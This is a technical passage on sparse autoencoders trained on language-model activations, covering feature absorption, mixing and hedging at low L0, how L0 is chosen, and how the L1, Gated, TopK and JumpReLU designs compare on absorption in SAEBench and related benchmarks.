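The smallest experiment used five orthogonal features. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. At that correlation, each of features 1 to 4 appears without feature 0 on at least a third of the inputs where it is present, so these pairs are far from hierarchies.

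A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. For an L0 of 1.8, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct solution, so any errors couldn't come from failing to find it. Training still moved the autoencoder away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of each other's features. With a correlation of −0.4, they gained a negative component of feature 0 instead, and with no correlation, the features didn't mix. Mixing grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

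A larger experiment had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 11 again learned every feature. One trained at 18 mixed some features but still had many correct latents, while at 5 every latent was wrong to some degree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the true features and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained autoencoder's was 2.73, or 44% lower, even though its latents were wrong.

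Raising L0 later in training didn't fully repair the damage. An autoencoder whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a low L0 leads training into a local minimum that is hard to leave, and that a high L0 creates no comparable pressure.

### Why mixing lowers the error

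Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Their theorem covers a TopK autoencoder with one latent per feature, orthogonal features, no biases, and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. In that setup, it requires only that on some inputs latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but latent $j$ is outside the top $k$.

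Tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, so that its column is $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, rescaled to length one. If the two features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, the squared error on those inputs becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this falls at a rate of $2m_i m_j$. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. With both strengths close to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tilt cuts the error from 1 to about 0.80 when feature $j$ has lost its place, and adds about 0.01 when feature $i$ appears without feature $j$.

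The theorem explains only part of the pattern. Because strengths are positive, it implies positive mixing for any two features that sometimes compete for a place, whatever their correlation. The experiments instead showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the direction reverses for anticorrelated features, but they don't prove this, and it doesn't follow from their formula.

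The decoder bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, probably accounts for the difference. Suppose feature B has no latent, and A's latent is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. The bias can supply the average amount of B on inputs without A. A's decoder column then only has to supply the average amount of B on inputs with A minus the amount already in the bias. The result is positive, zero or negative, matching the sign of the correlation between A and B.

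This simple calculation agrees with experiments in which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained single-latent autoencoders on two features. Feature A was present on 25% of inputs.

| Relation of B to A | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | Predicted amount of B in A's column | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None; the bias contained 0.2 of B |
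| B implies A | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of A's component |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Anticorrelated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative |

Chanin and colleagues call this effect hedging. A stronger L1 penalty prevented it for the positively correlated pair, because a latent containing some of B also fires when B appears alone, which makes the code less sparse. The penalty didn't help in the hierarchy, where B never appears alone, or with anticorrelated features, where a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

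These autoencoders had too few latents in total, and adding a second latent removed the mixing for both the correlated and the anticorrelated pair. The autoencoder in *Sparse but Wrong* has enough latents but can't use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the result as a version of hedging.

### One parent and one child under each account

An autoencoder's width can determine whether a parent–child pair of features leads to hedging or absorption. When the pair had only one latent, Chanin and colleagues found hedging, with both the latent's encoder and decoder containing the parent plus some of the child. With two latents, the same kind of pair produces absorption. Narrowing an autoencoder to reduce absorption therefore tends to increase hedging.

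| | Absorption | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Must the child imply the parent? | Yes, or nearly | No, a correlation is enough |
| Reconstruction error | Unchanged in the simplest proof; lower under a fixed budget | Lower |
| Parent latent's encoder | Subtracts the child's direction, so the latent misses those inputs | Has no such gap, and may include some of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder column | Correct | May include some of the child |
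| Negative components | In the parent latent's encoder only | In both encoder and decoder, for anticorrelated features |

Absorption and mixing can also compete. According to another theorem in *Sparse but Wrong*, when there are two features and two latents, and only one latent can fire on each input, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes the features. In the worked example, the parent appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The child never appears alone, so this is a strict hierarchy. All strengths are 1, and the table gives squared errors.

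| Dictionary | Columns, before rescaling to length one | Parent alone | Both present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$ and $f_2$ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Absorbed | $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare only the correct and mixed dictionaries. The absorbed dictionary follows from the same formulas and reconstructs every input exactly. It is also consistent with the theorem, since one of its columns combines both features. The theorem therefore shows that a low L0 makes the correct dictionary suboptimal, but not that the mixed dictionary will replace it when a hierarchy makes absorption possible.

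The absorbed dictionary also shows that a TopK latent can have a gap without any negative encoder weights. When both features are present, the latent for $f_1 + f_2$ has a value of 1.41 and the parent's latent has a value of 1. TopK keeps only the larger, so the parent's latent doesn't fire. Inspecting the encoder weights alone could miss this kind of absorption.

### Telling them apart in a language model

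The two effects can look the same in the decoder columns. In the five-feature experiment, a low L0 put some of feature 0 into the columns of four other latents. If feature 0 had been the parent of the other four features, those columns would have looked like partial absorption.

The projection measure of absorption uses these columns and by default counts any positive contribution from outside the main group, so it could count mixing as absorption. Suppose an activation has a projection of 8 on "starts with S". The main latent fires normally but supplies only 6, because mixing has tilted its column. Ten latents for correlated features supply 0.2 each. The absorption score is then $2/(6+2) = 0.25$, even though no child's latent has stopped the main one from firing.

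Mixing is less likely to affect the ablation measure, which counts only tokens on which no main latent fires. The steep rise in first-letter absorption in Gemma-2-2B is therefore harder to attribute to mixing than a rise in projection scores would be. Mixing could still contribute if it made main latents too weak to fire.

Chanin and colleagues devised a test that isolates hedging. They add new latents to a trained autoencoder, continue training, and check how the old decoder columns change. If an old latent was hedging, its decoder column loses the part that a new latent now represents. Absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder column the same. To allow for random drift, they subtract the change along random directions, and they give an unextended copy of the autoencoder the same extra training for comparison.

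In one case, they added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which set the style of web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for these and other kinds of links. Hedging should be strong in this sort of general-and-specific pair.

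With 64 added latents, the same test showed much more hedging in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. Some hedging remained at 65,536 latents. Very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, but much less than a narrow width did. This is weak evidence against mixing as the main problem at low L0, because the test is designed to detect features that lacked a latent. It could miss mixing between features that already have their own latents when those latents can't all fire at once, which is the case *Sparse but Wrong* describes.

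A better test would track three kinds of labelled concept pairs as L0 falls: strict hierarchies such as "short" and "starts with S", concepts that often appear together without implying each other, and concepts that rarely appear together. If absorption occurs, the parent's latent should fail to fire on particular children, with no matching change in the other pairs. Mixing should add positive components to the columns of correlated pairs and negative components to those of anticorrelated pairs. Recording both the columns and the inputs on which each latent fires would show how much each effect contributes. No published sweep appears to have made this comparison.

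Mixing is also harder to classify as an error in a language model than in artificial data. Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may merge correlated features. A latent that reproduces the merged direction would then describe the model correctly, even if a person would prefer two separate concepts.

### Why reconstruction plots can favour the wrong dictionary

Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lowest error at each L0. In the 50-feature experiment, researchers using this method would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. The trained autoencoders had lower error there because they mixed features, and at an L0 of 1 or 2 their latents barely resembled the true features. Absorption biases the comparison in the same way, because it can also lower the error at a fixed L0.

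Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same problem on a larger scale in *SynthSAEBench*. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly reduced how accurately latents detected the features. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction of the five types tested but recovered the features poorly. When more features overlapped in the same space, these autoencoders reconstructed better but matched the true features less well. Low reconstruction error at a given L0 is therefore poor evidence that the latents are right, particularly when L0 may be below its true value.

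### Choosing an L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder. Their measure is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of columns. For $h$ latents with columns $d_1, \dots, d_h$, it is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If two otherwise perpendicular columns of length one each contain 0.3 of the same extra feature, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.09. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average cosine. In the 50-feature experiment, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

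Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse-probing scores peaked near the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most openly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

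The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve at layer 5 was almost flat over a wide range above the elbow. There may also be no single correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The best L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. In the 50-feature data, an autoencoder with 25 latents did best near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were active on average.

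Absorption can also raise $c_{\text{dec}}$, so a rise does not prove that mixing is the cause. Full absorption gives a child's column a cosine of 0.71 with its parent's column and 0.5 with the column of another child that has absorbed the same parent. The elbow near 200 could therefore reflect absorption, mixing or both.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150, mainly as a compromise between many uses. Lower values often made latents easier for people to interpret. Higher values improved reconstruction, reduced absorption and made it easier to change one fact about an entity without changing others. Moderate values were sometimes best for sparse probing and for spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off latents can remove an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.

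In a later audit, Chanin found that spurious correlation removal was too unreliable to use, and so was targeted probe perturbation, a related test that favoured an L0 above 400. Discarding both removes some of the support for both moderate and very high L0 values. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. *Sparse but Wrong* used a benchmark of this kind, whereas the original SAEBench version had five datasets. SAEBench also focused on probes of single latents, while the layer 12 results in *Sparse but Wrong* used 16 latents at a time. Chanin is an author of all three works, so they aren't fully independent.

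The two recommendations are closer than they look. SAEBench trained autoencoders at target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, which are too far apart to distinguish 150 from 200. Its standard ReLU autoencoders also did best of all on single-latent probing at an L0 above 200.

An L0 of 200 is a reasonable starting point for a BatchTopK autoencoder of about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B if the latents will serve as detectors. Interpolating in Dvořák's sweep of the same model suggests that raising L0 from 50 to 200 would cut first-letter absorption from about 6% to 2%. A lower L0 may suit work that mainly involves reading and labeling latents, and single latents for first letters had their best F1 scores at an L0 of 100 or less. If L0 changes during training, it is better to start high and lower it, since the toy autoencoders recovered from a high start but not from a low one.

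## Do L1, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders absorb equally at the same L0?

They do not, but the differences between designs are less certain than the effect of L0. In SAEBench, the largest controlled comparison, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty absorbed more than any other design. The other designs differed less from one another, and a change in training has reversed part of the ranking once.

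L0 is the number of active latents. It doesn't measure how strongly they activate or what kept the others inactive, so two autoencoders can have the same L0 even though their training encourages absorption to different degrees.

### How each design limits the active latents

The L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs each compute one set of encoder values, $u = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$, and the Gated design computes two. All four use the same kind of decoder. They differ in how they turn encoder values into latent values and in what training adds to the squared reconstruction error.

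| Design | Value of a latent | Added to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | $u$ if positive, otherwise 0 | $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values |
| Gated | A separate magnitude if the gate value is positive, otherwise 0 | An L1 penalty on the gate values, plus the error of a second reconstruction |
| TopK | $u$ if it is among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | No sparsity penalty |
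| JumpReLU | $u$ if it exceeds the latent's threshold $\theta$, otherwise 0 | $\lambda$ times the number of active latents |

The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes ReLU with an L1 penalty as the first way of setting most latents to zero, and TopK and JumpReLU as later ones.

The losses suggest how each design would treat a parent feature such as "starts with S" and its child "short". The calculations below are illustrations, not published results. In them, the two feature directions are at right angles and both features have strength 1.

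### Penalties on strength: L1 and Gated

An L1 penalty makes latents weaker than the features they represent. If a feature of strength $a$ is active alone and its latent's column has the right direction, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets a latent value of 0.9 and a feature of strength 0.3 gets 0.2, an effect called shrinkage.

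Shrinkage can start absorption. In the ideal code for "short", both latents are 0.9, so the reconstruction lacks 0.1 of each direction. Tilting the "short" column slightly towards "starts with S" supplies some of the missing parent direction wherever "short" appears. The parent's latent can then weaken, which lowers the penalty. As in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, every small step lowers the loss, even if the parent's latent never reaches zero. An L1 autoencoder should therefore have a lot of partial absorption and some full absorption.

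P-annealing, a variant of this design, replaces the penalty with the sum of $z^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0 during training. This brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents. At $p = 0.5$ and the same $\lambda$, the first small step away from the ideal code reduces the penalty by about half as much as it does under L1.

The Gated design avoids shrinkage by computing two values for each latent:

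$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad m = W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}}$$

The gate value $\pi$ determines whether the latent fires, and the magnitude $m$ determines how strongly. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a rescaled copy of the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, so both values measure the same direction. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x-\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}\|_2^2$$

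where $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ is a second reconstruction made from the gate values alone. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the third term doesn't train the decoder. Without this term, training could shrink the gate values almost to zero at no cost.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the gate values on "short" are 0.9, but the magnitudes can both be 1, which makes the main reconstruction exact. The penalty also doesn't affect the decoder directly, so nothing pushes the "short" column towards its parent.

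However, the absorbed code is just as stable. If the "short" column already contains both directions, perhaps because it formed that way early in training, the gate penalty keeps the parent's latent off. The absorbed code also has the lower loss, since the last two loss terms total about 0.27 on "short", versus 0.38 for the ideal code. In this simple case, the result depends on where training starts.

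### Limits on number: TopK and JumpReLU

TopK has no sparsity penalty and therefore no shrinkage. Its training usually includes an auxiliary loss, but only to revive dead latents (those that have stopped firing). In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent fires depends on what else is present in the input.

Suppose training has moved half of the parent's direction into the "short" column. On "short", the child's latent is then 1.12 and the parent's is 0.5. If the input also contains features of strength 0.8 and 0.6, the parent's latent is not among the top $k = 3$ and doesn't fire. If the input contains only the 0.8 feature, the parent's latent fires. The same word could therefore activate the "starts with S" latent in one sentence but not in another.

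Whenever other latents displace the parent's latent from the active set, the reconstruction is missing half of the parent feature. Training can reduce this error by adding more of the parent feature to the child's decoder column, so partial absorption should tend to become full absorption when L0 is low.

BatchTopK normally switches to one fixed threshold after training. Once it does, a crowded sentence no longer pushes out the parent's latent.

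JumpReLU learns a fixed threshold for each latent during training. The count of active latents has no useful gradient, so training replaces the sharp step at the threshold with a smooth approximation, and only values close to the threshold affect how it is updated. A feature orthogonal to the others is worth activating a latent for when its squared strength exceeds $\lambda$, so the best threshold in this simple case is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or 0.3 when $\lambda = 0.09$.

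Moving a little of the parent into the "short" column does not lower the loss at first, because both latents still fire and the penalty is still $2\lambda$. The parent's latent switches off only when its value falls to 0.3, which happens once the child's column carries 0.7 of the parent. At that point the missing 0.3 adds an error of 0.09, which exactly cancels the drop in the penalty. Any further movement lowers the loss until absorption is complete.

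JumpReLU should therefore resist small amounts of absorption but absorb completely beyond a certain point. It should also have fewer weak firings than L1. In one toy experiment with an L1 penalty, the parent's latent still fired at 0.22 on joint inputs, which would be below this threshold.

| Design | Does a slightly weaker parent latent lower the loss? | Expected form of absorption |
|---|---|---|
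| ReLU with L1 | Yes, at every step | Partial and full |
| Gated | Not in this simple case | Depends on how the columns first form |
| TopK | Only if it frees a place for another latent | Full on crowded inputs |
| JumpReLU | Only once the latent falls below its threshold | Mostly full |

If these expectations are right, the ranking of the designs depends on the measure. SAEBench's projection score includes partial absorption, whereas the ablation measure counts absorption only when the main latents are inactive. An L1 autoencoder could therefore look much worse on the projection score than on the ablation measure.

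### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs: L1, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka. They trained each one on activations from either layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their target L0 values ranged from 20 to 640.

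Their main measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered, which shows how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activation. If $H$ is the model's prediction loss, the score is

$$\frac{H_{\text{zeroed}} - H_{\text{autoencoder}}}{H_{\text{zeroed}} - H_{\text{original}}}$$

where "zeroed" means replacing the activation with zeros. A score of 1 means that the autoencoder's errors don't harm prediction, and a score of 0 means that its output is no better than zeros.

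The table compares the architectures' reconstruction ranks with the findings on absorption, for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The reconstruction ranks apply at an L0 below 100.

| Design | Reconstruction rank | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | Less than ReLU with L1 |
| TopK | 2 | Less than ReLU with L1 |
| JumpReLU | 3 | Less than ReLU with L1 |
| Gated | 4 | Less than ReLU with L1, more than p-annealing |
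| Matryoshka | 5 | Least at commonly used L0 values |
| P-annealing | 6 | Less than Gated |
| ReLU with L1 | 7 | Most |

The clearest result among the four main designs is that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty absorb most. This fits the idea that penalising activation strength favours every small step towards absorption. By the same argument, the Gated design should have no such pressure, yet it still absorbed more than p-annealing at every sparsity. The argument therefore leaves out something important about Gated autoencoders.

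Small differences between the middle designs could be due to chance. In a summary of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues say that TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, Gated and JumpReLU are often difficult to tell apart on its measures. The seven designs, three widths, six L0 targets and two language models already make 252 combinations, which made it hard to repeat training runs.

Which architecture absorbs more can also depend on L0, even when the two are similar. Among the GPT-2 autoencoders with 24,576 latents described earlier, TopK had more full absorption of first letters than BatchTopK at an L0 of 60, but less at 240.

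### Wider autoencoders absorb more in every standard design

In SAEBench, absorption got worse in every design as width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, although only slightly in Matryoshka. It also increased with width in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use JumpReLU. Karvonen and colleagues tested these at widths from about 16,000 to a million, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

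Wider autoencoders probably absorb more because they have room for more word-specific latents, whatever their design. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that width worsens scores on several of their measures through feature splitting, because a concept divided among many narrow latents is harder to isolate.

Training could also contribute. The wide autoencoders in SAEBench have many more weights than the narrow ones but were trained on the same number of tokens, which might have left their latents less well formed.

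Wider autoencoders still had better reconstruction and higher interpretability scores. Someone who chose a width using those two measures would therefore tend to get more absorption.

### The autoencoders may not match in L0 or working width

Comparing designs at the same L0 requires matching their measured L0, not just their target L0. TopK, BatchTopK and SAEBench's Matryoshka autoencoders, which use BatchTopK, set the number of active latents directly. The other four designs rely on a sparsity penalty, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that they may miss their targets.

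Missing the target L0 can affect absorption as much as changing the autoencoder's design. In Dvořák's sweep of Gemma Scope autoencoders, each halving of L0 multiplied absorption by about 1.8. At that rate, an autoencoder with a target L0 of 80 and an actual L0 of 60 would have about 28% more absorption than intended, whatever its design. A fair comparison therefore has to plot absorption against measured L0, as SAEBench's charts do, and compare the designs at the same value.

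Increasing the penalty in a Gated autoencoder doesn't always lower L0. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained standard Gated autoencoders as a baseline for a new variant. On one set of activations from Pythia-1B, L0 fell to about 14 and then climbed back to about 20 as they kept increasing the penalty. This happened in all three training runs. Two Gated autoencoders can therefore have nearly the same L0 under quite different penalties, and the pressure to absorb may differ between them.

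Width has a similar problem, because dead latents count toward it but never fire. In one of the Gated baselines that Wieciech and colleagues trained, with an L0 of about 121, 83.5% of the 32,768 latents were dead, leaving only about 5,400 that fired. Since narrower autoencoders absorb less, a design with many dead latents could appear to resist absorption only because it has fewer working latents.

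It is unclear how far this applies to SAEBench's Gated autoencoders, because the baseline in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* used each latent's decoder column as its encoder direction, whereas SAEBench trained the encoder and decoder separately. Wieciech and colleagues also didn't measure absorption, but their results show why comparisons should report the number of live latents along with L0.

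### Retraining reversed the result for ReLU

An early version of SAEBench, released in December 2024, gave the opposite result for ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, which absorbed less than TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, especially at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues concluded at the time that the field had made absorption significantly worse by adopting the newer designs for their better reconstruction.

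Karvonen and colleagues then retrained the ReLU autoencoders, replacing the method in Bricken's original work with an updated recipe from Anthropic. By March 2025, the retrained ReLU autoencoders had the highest absorption of all the designs. The researchers think the earlier ones absorbed less because so many of their latents were dead.

This explanation is plausible because an autoencoder can't absorb "starts with S" into "short" if its latent for "short" never fires. Better training would revive such latents and make absorption possible in more places.

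The measure also changed between the two releases, which could account for part of the reversal. The first version counted a token only if the main latents failed to identify its letter and a single other latent supplied at least 40% of the activation's projection on the probe. The later version adds up the contributions of all absorbing latents and includes tokens on which the main latents still fire. If L1 autoencoders mainly show partial absorption, the later measure would raise their scores more than those of other designs. Scoring both sets of autoencoders with both measures would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the new measure.

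The December comparison also used JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope instead of training new ones. These differed from the others in their training text, context length and number of training tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with training time, and Gemma Scope had trained for much longer, so some of its extra absorption may have come from the longer training rather than from JumpReLU. The later version removed this problem by training JumpReLU autoencoders on the same data as the rest.

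Absorption figures for a single design also depend on the measure used. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for one Gemma Scope autoencoder, gives a mean full absorption score of 0.08 at a measured L0 of 80.47. Interpolating in Dvořák's sweep of the same layer and width gives an ablation rate of about 4% at that L0. Both figures describe Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders, so the twofold difference does not come from a difference in design.

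Nobody yet knows whether the projection measure overcounts equally in every autoencoder design. Dvořák tested for overcounting only in Gemma Scope, but planned to extend the test to another kind of autoencoder, such as TopK or Matryoshka, because the result might be specific to one training recipe.

### Results from other language models

The results for Pythia-160M don't confirm the order found in Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues report that reconstruction followed similar trends in both models, but absorption and several other measures based on labelled concepts showed substantially different patterns. They suspect the smaller model represents spelling less clearly, so they base their main comparison on Gemma.

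That is a reasonable choice, because a latent can't detect a concept that the model barely represents. But it means the ranking of designs comes from one layer of one model, and might not hold at other layers of Gemma-2-2B or in larger models.

In a small check on a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and colleagues trained L1 and TopK autoencoders on early layers and used the ablation measure to find first-letter absorption in both. The effect in language models therefore isn't limited to JumpReLU, or to autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

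Chanin and colleagues ran the Llama experiment to find out whether absorption occurred in different architectures, not to rank them. They had limited computing power, so they trained only a few autoencoders to add to the many JumpReLU ones in Gemma Scope. The results also don't give a comparison at the same L0, because L0 varied from layer to layer in the L1 autoencoders.

### A comparison with known hierarchies

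With artificial data, researchers know what the latents should represent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders, but not Gated ones, on data with thousands of known parent-child pairs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an automatic controller to correct missed L0 targets. During training, it tracks a running average of L0, raising the penalty when the average is above the target and lowering it when the average is below. The adjustments become much smaller near the target, which prevents overshooting. This brought the L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders to the same L0 as the others. They also trained five copies at each setting, and for most designs the copies differed too little to see on their charts.

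The hierarchies form 128 trees, each with a root feature and three levels below it. Every parent has four children, and at most one of them can be active at a time. Absorption could make a parent's latent miss most of the inputs where the parent is present. Suppose a parent is present on 20% of inputs and each of its four children on 4%. If all four children have absorbed the parent, the parent's latent fires only on the remaining 4% of inputs, so its recall is 20%, although its precision could still be perfect.

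At high L0, JumpReLU was slightly worse than BatchTopK at detecting the features. This surprised Chanin and Garriga-Alonso because the two designs are closely related. BatchTopK with a fixed threshold is much like a JumpReLU autoencoder in which all latents share one threshold. The gap therefore probably comes from training rather than from what either design can represent.

JumpReLU was also sensitive to initialization. With the usual initial threshold of 0.1 and the usual initial decoder column size, about 200 of its 4,096 latents died during training. Raising both settings to 0.5 greatly reduced that number. Replacing JumpReLU's usual auxiliary loss with TopK's reduced it further and improved reconstruction and feature detection at every L0. Two JumpReLU autoencoders with the same L0 and width could therefore have latents of different quality because of how they were trained.

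Dead latents were not a problem in the L1 autoencoders as long as the L1 penalty increased gradually at the start of training. This supports the view that the many dead latents in the first SAEBench release came from the training recipe rather than the L1 design.

However, *SynthSAEBench* doesn't report absorption separately from other errors. To isolate it from the same data, a researcher could take each parent that has its own latent, record the inputs on which that latent fails to fire, and check whether an active child's column contains the parent's direction. Repeating this for each design at the same L0 would compare the designs much more directly than the first-letter task does.

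### Does better reconstruction mean more absorption?

Better reconstruction does not consistently come with less absorption. In SAEBench, replacing ReLU with any other design improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. But Gated reconstructed better than p-annealing and also absorbed more. Matryoshka had the least absorption at commonly used L0 values, although four other designs reconstructed better at low L0.

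A design can reduce reconstruction error in several ways. Removing shrinkage improves reconstruction without changing what any latent represents. Absorption can also improve reconstruction at a fixed L0, but it makes the parent feature's latent less reliable. A chart of reconstruction against L0 shows only their combined effect.

The differences in reconstruction can also be very small. The loss recovered by the Gemma Scope autoencoder on Neuronpedia follows from three prediction losses: 2.94 for the unmodified model, 3.05 with the autoencoder's output in place, and 12.44 with zeros in place:

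$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.99$$

Replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable autoencoder will score close to 1. This one recovered 99% of the loss while explaining only 75% of the variance in the activations, and its full absorption score was still 0.08. Neither measure would detect absorption in the code for "short", because the output still contains the parent's direction.

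Reconstruction quality at a fixed L0 is therefore a poor predictor of how absorption differs between designs. The present evidence gives a reason to avoid only one standard design, ReLU with L1, which did worst on both reconstruction and absorption when trained with the newer recipe. The evidence doesn't justify choosing between Gated, TopK and JumpReLU on absorption alone. For these designs, it makes more sense to measure absorption in the particular autoencoder, at its actual L0 and number of live latents.

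## Can a sparse code avoid absorption?

A sparse code can avoid much of the absorption. Several training methods reduce first-letter absorption at a given L0, and they also provide a way to test the explanation for it. If autoencoders absorb features because turning off the parent's latent lets another latent fire at the same L0, then penalizing them for turning it off should help most at low L0, where one more active latent improves reconstruction most.

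A remedy can reduce absorption without weakening its link with L0. Suppose absorption is 12% at a low L0 and 2% at a high one. If a remedy reduces these rates to 6% and 1%, the low-L0 autoencoder still absorbs six times as much as the high-L0 one. The link would be weaker if the rates after the remedy were 3% and 2% instead.

### Tied encoder and decoder weights

An absorbed "starts with S" latent has the right decoder column, but its encoder weights subtract the direction for "short". Tied weights prevent this mismatch by using each latent's decoder column as its encoder weights too. In the four-feature toy experiment, tying the weights of the L1 autoencoder eliminated absorption. Tying also worked for ten features in nine dimensions, where the features had to overlap.

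A short calculation, meant as an illustration and not a published result, shows why. As before, the parent $f_1$ appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child $f_2$ on 5%. A tied parent latent with no bias needs a column orthogonal to $f_1 + f_2$ to stay off when both are present, so its column must point along $f_1 - f_2$. The decoder then adds some negative $f_2$ when the parent appears alone. The child's latent can cancel this if its column points along $f_1 + f_2$, but then it fires whenever the parent latent does.

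| Code | Latents active, parent alone | Latents active, both present | Contribution to L0 | Expected L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed, untied weights | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Parent silent on joint inputs, tied weights | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

All three codes reconstruct every input exactly. With tied weights, silencing the parent latent on "short" raises the average L0, because both latents then fire on every other S word. It would lower L0 only if the parent feature appeared with the child more often than alone, but no single word makes up half of all words that begin with S.

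Tying the weights increases interference. If two features have a cosine of 0.1, the latent for one has a value of 0.1 when only the other is present. Untied encoder weights can subtract this overlap, but doing so with tied weights also changes the latent's decoder direction. In the nine-dimensional experiment, the tied autoencoder found the right directions but no longer reconstructed its inputs perfectly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that latents with columns similar to other columns also had the largest differences between encoder and decoder. We would expect this if training uses the freedom of untied weights to reduce interference.

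Tying the weights also fails to prevent absorption in a TopK autoencoder. The earlier example with two latents and one active at a time, which follows the set-up of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, had tied weights. When both features were present, TopK still kept the child's stronger latent and set the parent's to zero.

Tied weights should therefore remove the link between absorption and L0 under an L1 penalty but not under a fixed budget. The toy results agree with the prediction for the L1 penalty. No one appears to have swept L0 with tied weights in a language model, so the effect of tying on the measured curve is unknown.

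### Matryoshka training

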